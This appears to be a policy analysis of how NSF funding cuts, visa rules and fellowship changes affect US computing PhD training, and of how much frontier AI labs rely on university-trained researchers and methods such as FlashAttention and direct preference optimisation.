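The most direct support for students comes from the GRFP, NSF's graduate fellowship programme. NSF awarded a record 2,599 fellowships in 2026, after initially cutting the number to 1,000 in 2025, Scientific American reports. These fellowships pay students whether or not their professors have grants, so they can replace research assistantships. But they cover many fields besides computing, and the increase may not last. According to Granted's *NSF Moved the GRFP Deadline Three Weeks Earlier* (2026), NSF's target for the next round is 1,500, which would be 42% fewer than in 2026.

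On 3 December 2026 NSF also invited universities to design faster routes from a bachelor's degree to a PhD, in its *Accelerated Bachelor's to PhD (AccelPhD)* (2026). Shorter degrees could eventually get researchers into jobs sooner, but the first proposals are due in March 2027, and universities would then have to set up the programmes and recruit students.

### Companies, donors, states and universities

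The budget of NSF's computing directorate, CISE, fell by at most about $170 million in FY2026. The table shows how much each other source would have to increase its funding to cover that drop by itself. The starting amounts are what each source gave to university computing research in FY2024, from the NCSES figures above.

| Source | FY2024 ($ million) | Increase needed to cover $170 million |
|---|---|---|
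| Universities' own funds | 857 | 20% |
| Business | 188 | 90% |
| Nonprofit organisations | 110 | 155% |
| State and local government | 96 | 177% |

These amounts predate the cuts, so they don't show whether other funders have since replaced the lost federal money. Companies could afford to replace it, but they would have to nearly double what they give university computing departments.

Companies often contribute in forms other than cash. The Genesis Mission has more than $800 million in commitments from its partners, which include companies and philanthropies. According to DOE's *U.S. Department of Energy Announces More Than $800 Million in Partner Commitments* (2026), the commitments include computing credits, access to AI models, expertise and some direct funding. AIP reports that Google is contributing $40 million in cloud credits and use of its models. Credits help a research group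 that already has students, but a university can't pay students with them.

Foundations usually pay in cash, but they cover less overhead than federal grants do. If a foundation replaces a federal grant that paid $1 million in direct costs plus 55% for overhead, and the foundation pays only 10% for overhead, the professor can employ the same students. However, the university receives $450,000 less for the laboratories where they work. A university that replaces a lot of federal money this way will usually have to spend more of its own money too.

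State governments currently contribute the least. NSF has tried to draw them in through a $100 million programme of regional AI hubs, which also has companies and philanthropies as partners. NSF says the hubs mainly expand access to computing power. Universities would need the smallest percentage increase to replace what was cut, but some were already running short of money to cover gaps between grants.

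### Richer departments at the top

Computing departments' research spending has grown despite the cuts. In the 57 US departments with complete records, median spending from outside sources rose 50.6%, from $6.6 million in 2020 to $10.0 million in 2025, according to the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*. Consumer prices rose by about a quarter over the same years, so the real increase was about 20%.

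The latest growth was uneven. Between 2024 and 2025, spending at the 90th percentile, the level that only a tenth of departments exceed, rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million. The 10th and 25th percentiles hardly changed from their range of $2 million to $5 million.

This is weak evidence that other money has replaced NSF grants. The Computing Research Association does not break spending down by funder, so the increase could be federal money from awards made before the cuts. A tenth of 57 departments is only about six, so a few large awards could account for much of the jump. The 57 departments include a larger share of the most research-intensive universities than the full survey does, so the figures probably understate how many departments did not share in the increase.

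The growth may still have protected frontier labs from some effects of the cuts. If the labs recruit mainly from the largest departments, they could find plenty of candidates even while smaller departments train fewer students. The loss would then fall mostly on students who can't move to a large department and on research subjects that large departments don't cover.

### Theory, independent evaluation and AI safety

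Replacement money can match the total that NSF withdrew and still leave important subjects unfunded. All 18 new Genesis challenges that the White House describes use AI as a tool for something else, such as drug discovery or weapons design. None of the five X-Labs topics in NSF (2026) is learning theory, interpretability or AI safety, although one covers AI for physical systems.

Theoretical research still gets some federal support. The MIT-led institute now plans to do theoretical research on AI itself, using methods from physics to understand AI systems. NSF's *New funding opportunity* invites large teams to propose computing research that looks at least a decade ahead, including theories of how machines learn. But a theorist who works with one or two students needs an ordinary grant, and NSF has been awarding far fewer of those in mathematics and computing. Computing credits help little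 because theoretical research mostly needs people.

Company money is least suitable for independent evaluation of companies' own models, because the funder has an interest in the result. The government can do some of this testing itself through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, the standards agency. In July 2026 Kratsios told Congress that NIST's evaluation work would benefit from more resources and that the government struggled to recruit AI experts, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Lays Out ‘Golden Age’ AI Vision for American Science*. The centre's director resigned that month after three months in the job, AIP reports.

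The grants that NSF cancelled in April 2025 also included research on the misuse of AI, such as work on detecting deepfakes, according to Nextgov/FCW's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education*. NSF's director at the time had said the agency would no longer fund research against misinformation that could be used to restrict Americans' speech. Social media companies have their own reasons to detect deepfakes, but less reason to publish how often their detection fails.

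In AI safety, private donors were already important before the cuts. NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme offered about $20 million for research on making machine learning systems safe. Half came from NSF and half from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and its partner foundation Good Ventures. The last deadline for proposals was in January 2024, a year before the cuts began, so the cuts did not close the programme. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million for technical AI safety research.

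In AI safety, private money could therefore plausibly cover a loss of NSF grants. Researchers would then depend heavily on a few donors and on frontier labs that employ their own safety researchers. If one large donor changed its priorities, a professor who had just promised a student five years of support might have nowhere else to apply.

Shared research facilities are harder to replace with many small gifts. In 2024 NSF awarded $9 million to the National Deep Inference Fabric, a project led from Northeastern University that lets researchers inspect and change the calculations inside large AI models without running the models on their own machines. It needs maintenance engineers as well as computing power. It works only with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, so academics still need a frontier lab's permission to look inside its closed models.

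## Whether fewer computing PhDs are being trained, and why

American universities awarded a record number of computer science PhDs in 2025, but the number of students starting a PhD in the field fell by 15%. NSF's cuts came too late to explain much of that decline. For autumn 2026, leading universities made 15% fewer doctoral offers across all fields. Lost federal funding is a better explanation for this drop, though stricter visa policy reduced foreign applications at the same time.

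### More graduates, fewer new students

The Computing Research Association measures trends in a fixed group of 63 departments that reported their doctoral enrolment and degrees every year from 2020 to 2025. Using the same departments each year prevents missing replies from looking like a decline. Most of the 63 are at large research universities, and two are Canadian. The table covers their computer science programmes. Figures marked "about" are calculated from percentages in the survey.

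| | 2020 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New PhD students | about 1,230 | about 1,700 | 1,446 |
| PhDs awarded | 897 | 1,164 | 1,351 |
| All PhD students | 8,059 | about 9,580 | 10,056 |

The 2025 intake was about 255 students smaller than in 2024, or four per department, but still 17.8% larger than in 2020. Intake peaked at 1,714 in 2021, dipped in 2022 and almost returned to its peak by 2024. Some of the 2025 fall may therefore be a return to a more normal level.

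Degrees kept rising because most of the 2025 graduates had started around 2019 or 2020. The big class of 2021 will mostly finish in 2026 and 2027, so the record may not last long. The Computing Research Association thinks degrees may already be near their peak, but its own survey gives some reason to expect more. The 70 computer science departments that made a forecast expected to award an average of 24 PhDs the next year, while the 88 that reported degrees for 2025 had averaged 20. (They are not the same departments, so this is only a hint.)

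The figures for total enrolment are harder to trust. The 63 departments took in 95 more students in 2025 than they graduated, so enrolment should have grown by at most 95, and by less if any students dropped out, but they reported growth of about 480. Perhaps some departments changed how they count, or moved master's students onto the PhD without listing them as new. Some may also have failed to report all their new students, which would exaggerate the 15% fall in new students. In a wider group of 123 departments, covering all of computing, the Computing Research Association found that total doctoral enrolment fell by 2.2%, from 18,093 to 17,686.

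### Offers for autumn 2026

The main figures for autumn 2026 come from 55 members of the Association of American Universities (AAU), which admitted 15% fewer doctoral applicants than in 2025, the second large fall in a row (Miller and Smith, *New PhD Admissions Data Show Threat to U.S. STEM Workforce, Breakthroughs, Innovations*). International applications fell by 21% and domestic ones rose by 3%.

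These figures count offers, and enrolment can be quite different. In 2025 the physics department at the University of Illinois made a third fewer offers than usual because it wanted 45 to 50 new students, but it got 78, according to Physics Today's *Funding uncertainties muddle graduate admissions* (2025). When many universities make fewer offers at once, applicants have fewer to choose from and are more likely to accept the one they get.

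Kornbluth said in May that MIT's new graduate enrolments for autumn 2026 were close to 20% below their 2024 level, a fall of about 10% a year. Her figure excludes the business school and a one-year master's programme in electrical engineering and computer science, because both were still admitting students. It therefore includes computing PhD students, along with MIT's other master's students.

Nobody seems to have published a national count of new computing PhD students for 2026, but reports from a few universities give some indication. Georgetown's computer science department is taking smaller PhD classes, according to The Hoya. Bonette (2025) reports in *Princeton's Graduate School Will Extend Fewer Offers to Applicants* that Princeton cut offers for 2026 in every graduate programme, including computer science, except four new ones in biophysics, bioengineering, quantum science and materials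 science. Miller and Smith write that universities have turned away highly qualified applicants in AI, but they don't say how many.

If the 63 computing departments cut their intake by another 15% in 2026, they would take in about 1,230 students, almost exactly as many as in 2020. That would undo the growth of the early 2020s but fall far short of the collapse that some university leaders warn of.

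### Why the 2025 fall came too early

Departments usually decide on their offers in the autumn and winter, after asking professors how many students they can support. Applicants then have until 15 April to accept. NSF began its mass grant terminations after that deadline, on 18 April 2025 (Zhang 2025, *Funding Cuts Hit STEM Career Pipelines*). Nearly all of its shortfall in new awards also came after the deadline.

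Fear of cuts affected graduate admissions in some departments in 2025. By 6 March, weeks after NIH announced its cap on indirect costs, the University of Pennsylvania, West Virginia University and the University of California, San Diego had reportedly reduced or withdrawn graduate offers (Fore, 2025). The University of Delaware made 725 offers that year, down from 901 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The physics department at Oregon took six students instead of its usual 18 or so. But at Wisconsin, a member of the physics admissions committee told Physics Today that the department had done nothing unusual.

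Visa delays might still have kept foreign students who accepted offers in April from arriving in September. The administration paused interviews for new student visas in May 2025, which left long backlogs, according to AIP. This matters a great deal in computing because about 70% of new computer science PhD students whose residency is known come from abroad.

Computing enrolment also fell at levels where research grants hardly matter. In 2025, the number of new computer science students in the Computing Research Association's survey fell by 12.9% for bachelor's degrees and 10.3% for master's degrees. Visa problems probably explain some of the master's decline. Few bachelor's students at American universities need a visa or a research grant, so something else was also discouraging people from studying computing or preventing them from doing so.

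Between 2022 and 2025, international applications to computing PhD programmes rose by 88% and domestic ones by 44%, so a lack of interest probably doesn't explain any fall in the number of PhD students. In 2025 departments made offers to only about one in eight applicants, so most departments could have filled their places several times over if they had been able to pay for the students and get them into the country.

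### What physics adds

Physics is a useful comparison because it was subject to the same visa rules and relied on many of the same funders. Mulvey and Owens (2026), in *Federal Funding and Visa Uncertainty Shape Fall 2026 Graduate Admissions*, report that the number of first-year graduate students in physics fell by 8% in autumn 2025, with domestic students down 5% and international students down 11%. Department heads had expected a larger fall, of about 13%, that April.

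The fall in computing was almost twice as large. Computing has more foreign students, but that explains only a little of the difference. If computing had lost domestic and foreign students at the same rates as physics, its intake would have fallen by about 9%.

Federal cuts don't easily explain the remaining six percentage points either. *Existential dread*, a survey of physicists (Sundstrom, Olivant and Brewe, 2026), describes AI as one of the areas less at risk of cuts, and NSF's new awards later fell further in mathematics and the physical sciences than in computing. Based on funding alone, physics should have done worse than computing. The six points must therefore come mostly from something particular to computing, or from errors in the count.

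The unusually high intake of 2024 is one possible reason for a smaller intake the next year. Those students need support for years, so a department that has just taken a large class has less room for the next one. Students who started in 2021 were also still enrolled, in their fifth year. Even before the presidential election, Illinois had planned to shrink its physics intake after an unusually large class in 2024.

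Computing departments also have fewer professors to supervise students. In the Computing Research Association's fixed group, the number of assistant professors fell by 6.6% in 2025, associate professors by 1.1% and full professors by 5.4%. Some professors presumably left for companies. If each remaining professor took on as many new students as before, the loss of professors would account for less than half of the 15% fall.

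### American and foreign applicants in 2026

By autumn 2026, departments had had a full year to react to the cuts, and the figures make it easier to separate the effects of funding from those of visa policy. A funding shortage reduces the number of places for everyone, while visa policy directly affects only foreign applicants.

The table compares the University of Arizona with other public universities in the AAU. The figures cover all fields and come from Smith (2026), *U of A grows doctoral admissions, talent*, an article published by the university.

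| Change from 2025 to 2026 | Applications | Offers |
|---|---|---|
| Americans, other public universities | +2% | −13% |
| Americans, Arizona | +8% | +3% |
| Foreigners, other public universities | −20% | −17% |
| Foreigners, Arizona | −26% | −1% |

Public universities made 13% fewer offers to Americans, even though slightly more Americans applied. The obvious explanation is that these universities had less money for students, or were less sure they would have it in three years. Visa rules can't directly explain fewer offers to Americans, and only private universities pay the higher federal tax on endowments.

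Arizona lost more foreign applicants than its peers but still made almost as many offers to foreigners as before. In March 2025 it had set up a fund to support research groups during gaps in their grants, and it says it met nearly all requests. This suggests universities with enough money can cope with fewer foreign applications, at least for a while. But the university was advertising its own success, and several of the colleges that grew, such as management, nursing and public health, have little to do with computing.

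Some commentators doubt that research cuts are the main cause. Chance Layton of the National Association of Scholars, a conservative-leaning group, told The College Fix that the cuts contributed but that the loss of international students mattered more (*Ph.D. admissions fell 15% over past year as international applications drop*). Marguerite Bowling of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, suggested that better jobs might be drawing people away from PhDs. But more Americans are applying to PhD programs, which is evidence against her explanation.

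Layton's explanation is harder to dismiss because visa policy can also reduce PhD places for Americans indirectly. Many universities depend on tuition from foreign master's students, and total master's enrolment in computing fell by about a quarter in 2025 across 122 departments. A department that loses these students loses tuition income and needs fewer teaching assistants, and many computing PhD students fund their studies through those jobs. The department could therefore have fewer PhD places even if it kept all its research grants.

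Visas seem to have mattered more in physics than in the AAU figures. Mulvey and Owens found that 55% of physics and astronomy departments made fewer offers to foreign students for 2026. For American students, departments were split fairly evenly between those making more, fewer and about the same number of offers. The survey covers only 81 departments and doesn't measure how many places each one cut, but it suggests that the AAU's 13% may not apply to every science.

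Visa policy may well matter more from 2027. Under a rule issued in July 2026, international students will be admitted for a fixed four years instead of until they finish their degrees. Most computing PhD students need longer than that, so those on visas will presumably have to apply for an extension in the middle of their research. In the Council of Graduate Schools' survey for *Status of International Graduate Students in the United States* (2026), 78% of institutions expected the change to reduce international applications. The administration has also proposed a $100,000 fee for the permit that lets foreign graduates work in the United States after their degrees. That could matter more than the stipend to someone who wants to do a PhD and then join an American AI company.

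### Graduate fellowships

NSF separately cut its graduate fellowship programme, the GRFP, in 2025 and then expanded it in 2026. It had planned 2,300 new fellowships for 2025 but announced only 1,000 in April. It added 500 in June, mostly in fields such as AI and quantum science, and announced a record 2,599 in 2026.

The table uses figures from Grant Witness (2026). The last column divides all the money NSF committed to the programme in a year by the number of new fellows.

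| Year | New fellows | Money committed per new fellow |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2,193 | $112,000 |
| 2023 | 2,555 | $106,000 |
| 2024 | 2,036 | $112,000 |
| 2025 | 1,500 | $258,000 |

NSF committed $387 million to its Graduate Research Fellowship Program (GRFP) in 2025, more than in any of the previous three years, but supported the fewest new fellows of the four years because it had switched to funding each fellowship in full upfront. In February 2026, Grant Witness expected this change to limit the next round to about 1,100 fellows, but the actual number was 2,599. NSF probably went back to paying most fellows year by year. At the full cost of $159,000 per fellowship given in NSF's call for 2027 applications, funding all 2,599 upfront would have cost about $413 million, and Congress had provided $285 million.

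NSF's record 2,599 PhD fellowships don't make up for lost research assistantships in computing. Only 103 were listed under AI or machine learning, according to Scientific American's *NSF awards record number of coveted Ph.D. fellowships in surprise move*. Other computing fellows may work on AI too, but the fellowships are open only to US citizens and permanent residents, which rules out most new computer science PhD students.

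A fellowship lasts three years, so a typical computing student still needs nearly three more years of support from a grant, a teaching post or the university. The fellowship doesn't cover the professor's equipment, computing time or other staff. It does free money the department would have spent on that student, which may let the department admit someone else, including someone from abroad. But the number of fellows went from 2,036 to 1,500 to 2,599 in two years, so a department can't plan its intake around the programme.

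The number of NSF graduate fellowships will probably fall again. NSF's target of 1,500 awards for 2027 matches the administration's budget request, although Congress could fund more (Zhang, 2026, *NSF Graduate Research Fellowships Expected to Fall Next Year*). Since the 2026 round, NSF has also barred second-year PhD students from applying. It gave so little warning that some students who had waited a year to apply lost their chance.

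NSF has started a small programme that is closer to an assistantship. Universities pay for the first year of a student's four-year PhD, and NSF pays for the rest. Companies contribute at least $100,000 per student, according to Higher Ed Dive. The first students were due to start in autumn 2026.

Cuts to undergraduate research could eventually reduce the number of Americans who apply for PhDs. NSF pays for summer programmes in which undergraduates work in a research group, often for the first time. Zhang reports that researchers counted 52 new grants for these programmes in 2025, compared with around 200 in a normal year. Students who missed out that summer would mostly start a PhD in 2026 or later, so any effect on applications is only beginning.

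### AI and career plans

AI itself may now be changing who wants an academic career. In autumn 2026, three MIT mathematicians surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions, most of them in the United States. About 70% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, 2026). Almost all answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated solutions to open problems.

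Some respondents no longer enjoyed the work as much, or doubted that their results would matter. One was thinking of moving into AI safety. Others connected AI with funding, including one who imagined a university administrator choosing between $2,000 of AI use for a professor and $40,000 a year for a postdoc, and had "no faith" that the administrator would choose well.

Brandenberger and colleagues describe the survey as an informal temperature check. They distributed it through departmental email lists, conference group chats and word of mouth, so people worried about AI may have been more likely to answer. The question that produced the 70% figure also didn't ask for a reason. The survey was about AI, which is surely a large part of the reason, but some respondents may also have been thinking of the job market or federal cuts.

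The AI results that alarmed these mathematicians mostly came after computing departments took fewer students in 2025 and universities made fewer offers for 2026, so the survey can't explain either drop. It also didn't cover whether people still wanted to start a PhD. Applications for autumn 2027, many of which are due this month, are the first that could show whether the AI results are putting people off. If American applications fall after several years of growth, it will be much harder to tell how much of any further decline in new PhD students is due to the cuts.

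Frontier labs may even gain when mathematicians give up on university careers, since some of them will look for work in AI. But the labs would be hiring people universities have already trained, who would no longer be there to train others.

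## What frontier labs take from universities now

Frontier labs get trained researchers and published methods from universities. But they hire only a small share of each year's new computing PhDs, and company researchers developed most of the known methods behind recent language models.

### How many lab researchers have PhDs

No frontier lab publishes full figures on its researchers' education. The best available number comes from a page for job applicants at Anthropic, *Shape how AI meets the world*. According to the page, about half of its technical staff have PhDs, and about half had no machine learning experience before they joined. Technical staff presumably include many software engineers who do little research, so the PhD share is probably higher among researchers. Anthropic was trying to encourage applicants without degrees, so it had no reason to exaggerate the PhD share.

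The share of people with PhDs may also be higher in the most sought-after teams. In 2025 someone on X posted a spreadsheet, supposedly from a Meta employee, that listed 44 people in Meta's new superintelligence team. Neowin's *Meta's Superintelligence team staffed by 50% Chinese talent, 40% ex-OpenAI* reports that three quarters of them had PhDs. The list is unverified, and the team was hardly typical, since Meta was offering some recruits more than $150 million, according to NDTV's *List of 44 People in Meta's Superintelligence Team Revealed*.

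PhDs may matter less to employers than they used to. According to SignalFire's *Hire from these 9 AI-vy League companies, not Ivy League schools* (2024), the share of AI hires with PhDs or degrees from top universities has fallen significantly since 2015. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that was promoting its own recruitment data, doesn't give the percentages.

It is hard to say who counts as a researcher. *The AI Roles Continuum* (2026) cites Anthropic's description of its staff: "Engineers here do lots of research, and researchers do lots of engineering". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says in *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* that datasets based on job titles or skills can also include too many people who don't develop AI.

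Author lists help only a little in finding out where a lab's researchers studied. OpenAI names the contributors to o1, its first reasoning model, but doesn't say where they studied. Their backgrounds vary. Noam Brown and Hongyu Ren have American PhDs, Ilya Sutskever studied in Toronto, and Jason Wei went into industry with a bachelor's degree.

### Where they studied, and what

No reliable figure exists for the share of lab researchers who trained in the United States. AI World, a European website about AI, reports that the ten universities that supply the most OpenAI staff are all American. This fits with everything else known about the company, but the ranking doesn't show how many staff came from those universities or which degrees they took there.

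A researcher's nationality is a poor guide to where they trained. Half of the people on the Meta list reportedly came from China, and some of them probably have American PhDs. In 2022, 59% of AI-related PhDs from US universities went to people who weren't US citizens, according to the *AI Talent Report* by President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers. Of the 2025 computing PhDs whose location was known, 92.9% took a job in the United States after graduating, according to the Computing Research Association. So American universities both find and train foreign researchers for the labs.

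The labs also recruit from many fields. US universities awarded 205 PhDs in "artificial intelligence" in 2022, compared with 1,484 in "computer science". The Council of Economic Advisers thinks thousands of researchers in fields like mathematics could also do the work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has a PhD in biophysics, and his co-founder Chris Olah, who leads much of its research on the inner workings of models, has no degree.

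This flexibility makes the labs less dependent on computer science departments, but it doesn't fully protect them from the cuts. By July 2026, NSF's new awards had fallen further in mathematics and physical sciences, where the labs also recruit, than in computing.

### Hiring from other companies

Many of the labs' best-known researchers came from another company. Of the 44 people on the Meta list, 40% had worked at OpenAI, 20% at Google DeepMind and 15% at Scale AI, which supplies training data. OpenAI lists one of them, Trapit Bansal, as a foundational contributor to o1.

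An earlier generation of researchers came from Google Brain, a research group that Google later merged into DeepMind. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes it as the main training ground for the people who built today's frontier models, including Sutskever, Amodei and Olah. Google Brain also ran a residency that taught deep learning to people from other fields. Companies can therefore do some training themselves, though many of their trainees already have a research degree.

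The largest dataset on lab staff, which the British firm Zeki Data compiled from public information, covers 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that 25% of the people who left DeepMind in the past year went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Nolan gives no figures on degrees or on how many people came straight from a university.

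When one frontier lab hires from another, the total number of researchers at the labs stays the same. Since 2022 the number of researchers and engineers has grown by about 97% a year at OpenAI and 152% a year at Anthropic, so some of the new staff must have come from outside the frontier labs, whether from universities, other technology companies or abroad.

### How many new PhDs reach the labs

In 2025, 935 of the 1,515 new US computing PhDs with known jobs (61.7%) went into industry, according to the Computing Research Association. (The 61.4% given earlier covers a smaller, fixed group of departments.) Departments didn't know what another 578 graduates were doing. If those graduates went into industry at the same rate, the total was about 1,290, including those who joined banks, chipmakers and small start-ups.

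A rough calculation suggests that leading AI companies hired about 100 to 290 new US computing PhDs in the last year, or 8% to 23% of those who entered industry. Nolan reports that research and engineering hiring has grown by 23% a year. If the staff of Zeki's ten companies grew at that rate, the companies added about 3,900 people. If half of the new staff had PhDs, as at Anthropic, that makes about 1,950. The range comes from assuming that 5% to 15% of those 1,950 people had just finished a computing PhD in the United States.

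The 5% and 15% are guesses, and Zeki's ten companies probably include some that aren't frontier labs. Job advertisements also suggest fairly small numbers. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) reports that research made up 12% of Anthropic's open roles and 7% of OpenAI's in March 2026. It also reports that OpenAI's 21 openings for chip development were 3% of its total, which implies about 700 openings, about 50 of them in research. But a single advertisement can lead to ten hires or none.

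If 15% fewer people graduated in computing in the US and these companies hired 15% fewer of them, the companies would lose about 15 to 45 recruits a year. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because the labs can outbid almost anyone. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You Need* summarises a study of 42,000 AI researchers in the United States. By the end of the study, the best-paid 1% in industry earned at least $1.94 million a year, compared with $392,000 for the best-paid 1% in universities. A shortage of graduates would therefore hurt universities and less wealthy companies first. In the Computing Research Association's fixed group of departments, the share of new computing PhDs going into academia had already fallen from 40.1% in 2024 to 33.1% in 2025.

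Counting first jobs understates what the labs get from universities, because many people join a frontier lab only after several years elsewhere. The number of recruits is also a poor measure of their importance, since a few people with unusually good ideas could matter more to a lab than a hundred others.

Universities train those people and also help labs find them. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu followed 150,000 computer science researchers in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (2026) and found that papers at AI conferences predicted a move to a top technology company more strongly than a move to a university job. Students write many of those papers while a grant pays their stipend, so the public pays for part of the labs' recruitment.

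### Four university methods since 2022

The table shows three technical methods and one test that researchers at American universities published in 2022 or 2023. The funders listed are those the researchers thanked in their papers, but the papers don't show how much each funder paid.

| Method | University | Main funders | Reported result | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention | Stanford, Buffalo | NSF, NIH, Navy, Army, companies | Up to 3 times faster training of GPT-2 | Meta's Llama 3, OpenAI's gpt-oss |
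| Direct preference optimisation | Stanford | Navy, Stanford | Preferred summaries 61% of the time, against 57% for the usual method | Llama 3 |
| Paged attention | Mainly Berkeley | Gifts from companies | 2 to 4 times as many requests served | vLLM, widely used software for running open models |
| SWE-bench | Princeton, Chicago | NSF, Oracle | Best model solved 2% of tasks at launch | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reported scores on it or a version of it |

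FlashAttention speeds up the step in which a language model compares every word in a text with every other. A text of 8,000 words requires 64 million comparisons. Earlier software wrote all the results to the chip's main memory and then read them back, which often took longer than the arithmetic. Tri Dao and colleagues got the same results faster by splitting the calculation into blocks small enough for the chip's faster internal memory. GPT-2 trained up to three times as fast as with a popular open-source implementation. The gain over well-optimised software was smaller, with BERT-large, an older Google model, training 15% faster than the record at the time.

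Direct preference optimisation is a simpler way to train a chatbot on people's choices between two answers. The usual method first trains a second model to predict which answer people will prefer, then uses reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to give answers that the second model scores highly. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues showed that a developer can skip the second model. Their method directly makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, while discouraging large changes from the original chatbot. In the table, GPT-4 preferred the new method's summaries to ones written by people 61% of the time, compared with 57% for the usual method. That improvement is modest, and the main benefit is that the new method is much easier to use.

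Paged attention saves memory when a company runs a model for many users at once. The model has to store some of its calculations for every conversation. Older systems reserved enough memory for the longest possible answer, and Woosuk Kwon and colleagues found that only about 20% to 38% of it held useful data. They divided the memory into small pages and assigned them only when needed, a method operating systems have used for decades. Companies including Google, Microsoft and Intel supported the research with gifts. Private money helped pay for useful university research in this case, though the companies had an obvious interest in cheaper ways to run models.

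SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix real problems in open-source software. It gave the labs a shared target just as they began to build coding agents, and in 2024 OpenAI released a checked subset of 500 tasks. Shunyu Yao, who co-wrote the SWE-bench paper, joined OpenAI after his PhD at Princeton.

Federal money supported three of the four projects, and NSF supported two. The four aren't a random sample, so they don't show what share of useful university methods depends on NSF.

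### Whether the labs would have found them anyway

Companies would probably have developed something like each of these methods within a year or so. In December 2021, almost six months before FlashAttention, Markus Rabe and Charles Staats at Google published a way to reduce the memory that attention needs. They aimed to save memory rather than time, but they had already worked out part of the solution. Other Google researchers published an alternative to the usual method of training on preferences in May 2023, the same month as direct preference optimisation. Paged attention applied a very old idea to a new problem that was costing companies a lot of money.

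Even a short delay can be expensive, however. Anthropic was projected to spend $4.1 billion on training in 2025. If a method that made all of that training 15% faster arrived six months sooner, the company would save about $270 million, more than a quarter of CISE's annual budget. The real saving could be much smaller, because 15% was the gain on one older model and a lab might already have had faster software of its own.

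Publication also saves each lab from solving the same problem separately. A published method speeds up the whole field, but it gives no single lab an advantage, and Chinese labs benefit as well as American ones.

University benchmarks are harder for labs to replace. Labs write their own tests, but customers and governments have less reason to trust a company's tests of its own models.

### Company and university shares of progress

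*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogs 36 methods used to pretrain two open models, Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. The paper labels 29 of the methods as industry work and seven as academic.

| Published | Methods | From universities | From US universities |
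|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2021 | 15 | 4 | 1 |
| 2022–2024 | 21 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 36 | 7 | 4 |

The three recent academic methods are a Berkeley technique for spreading long texts over many chips, a way to finish training on especially good data, and FlashAttention. The numbers are too small to show a trend, but American universities were still contributing methods in 2024.

Barnett's list probably understates universities' role. It covers only pretraining, so it leaves out direct preference optimisation, paged attention and SWE-bench. It also gives each method a single label. A method for running models with less precise numbers is labelled "industry", though its lead author, Tim Dettmers, was a PhD student at the University of Washington. Barnett also warns that developers tend to cite their own organisation's work, and DeepSeek had developed five of the 17 methods he found in its model.

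Some methods also take a long time to become useful. Stanford researchers published a technique in 2014 for dividing work within a graphics chip, and DeepSeek-V3 used it ten years later. Anyone evaluating that research in 2020 would have found no effect on frontier AI.

A list of methods gives a small improvement the same weight as the transformer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much compute different methods saved. An earlier study found that models needed about 22,000 times less compute in 2023 than in 2012 to reach the same performance. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without particular methods, then extrapolated the results to models the size of those in 2023. They could account for a 3,360-fold saving.

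Two changes made up 88% of that saving, measured on a logarithmic scale so that successive improvements add up. Switching from an older type of network to the transformer contributed a factor of 352, and better balancing a model's size with the amount of text it learns from contributed a factor of 3.7. Barnett lists both as industry work, from Google and DeepMind. All the other methods in the total contributed a factor of only about 2.6 together.

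This is the best evidence that companies produced most of the recent progress in pretraining, but the measure understates universities' contribution. It counts the arithmetic a model needs, so it misses the gain from FlashAttention, which does nearly the same arithmetic much faster. Gundlach and colleagues also excluded improvements in training data because the estimates were too uncertain. Their own models had at most 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model, so the factor of 352 depends heavily on extrapolation. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues more broadly that popular estimates of gains in training efficiency are misleading.

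Neither Barnett nor Gundlach and colleagues credit the earlier research that a method built on. For example, the transformer is credited with all 352 parts of its gain, leaving no credit for the Montreal researchers who introduced modern attention.

### What research papers show

Universities still write most of the papers on large, general-purpose AI models. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) counts 4,851 from academic institutions and 1,425 from companies, though Google and Microsoft each published more than any single university.

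Companies fund a disproportionate share of influential AI papers. According to *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of unfunded papers. This doesn't prove that industry-funded research is better. Companies can choose to fund researchers who are already successful, and other researchers may cite a paper because it comes with a model they can use.

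Academic research seems more original, at least in language processing. *Exploring Novelty Differences between Industry and Academia* (2026) finds that universities' papers and patents are more novel than companies', and that joint projects look more like company work. But a 2024 study by Liang and colleagues, summarised in *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026), found that company teams' papers were more likely to be disruptive and highly cited.

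Both findings can be true. University researchers may try more unusual ideas, most of which fail, while companies have the money to show that an idea works on a large model. In that case, cuts to university research would first reduce the variety of ideas available to the labs, and it could take years for anyone to notice.

### What the labs no longer publish

Almost all the evidence on methods comes from models whose developers describe how they built them. OpenAI usually keeps such details secret, but in 2025 it published *gpt-oss*, a technical description of an open model. The model uses a method from the University of Edinburgh for keeping the numbers inside a network at a stable scale, and OpenAI credits FlashAttention with making training faster. But OpenAI may have left its most valuable methods out of a model it gave away, so its best models could rely less on university research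 than gpt-oss does.

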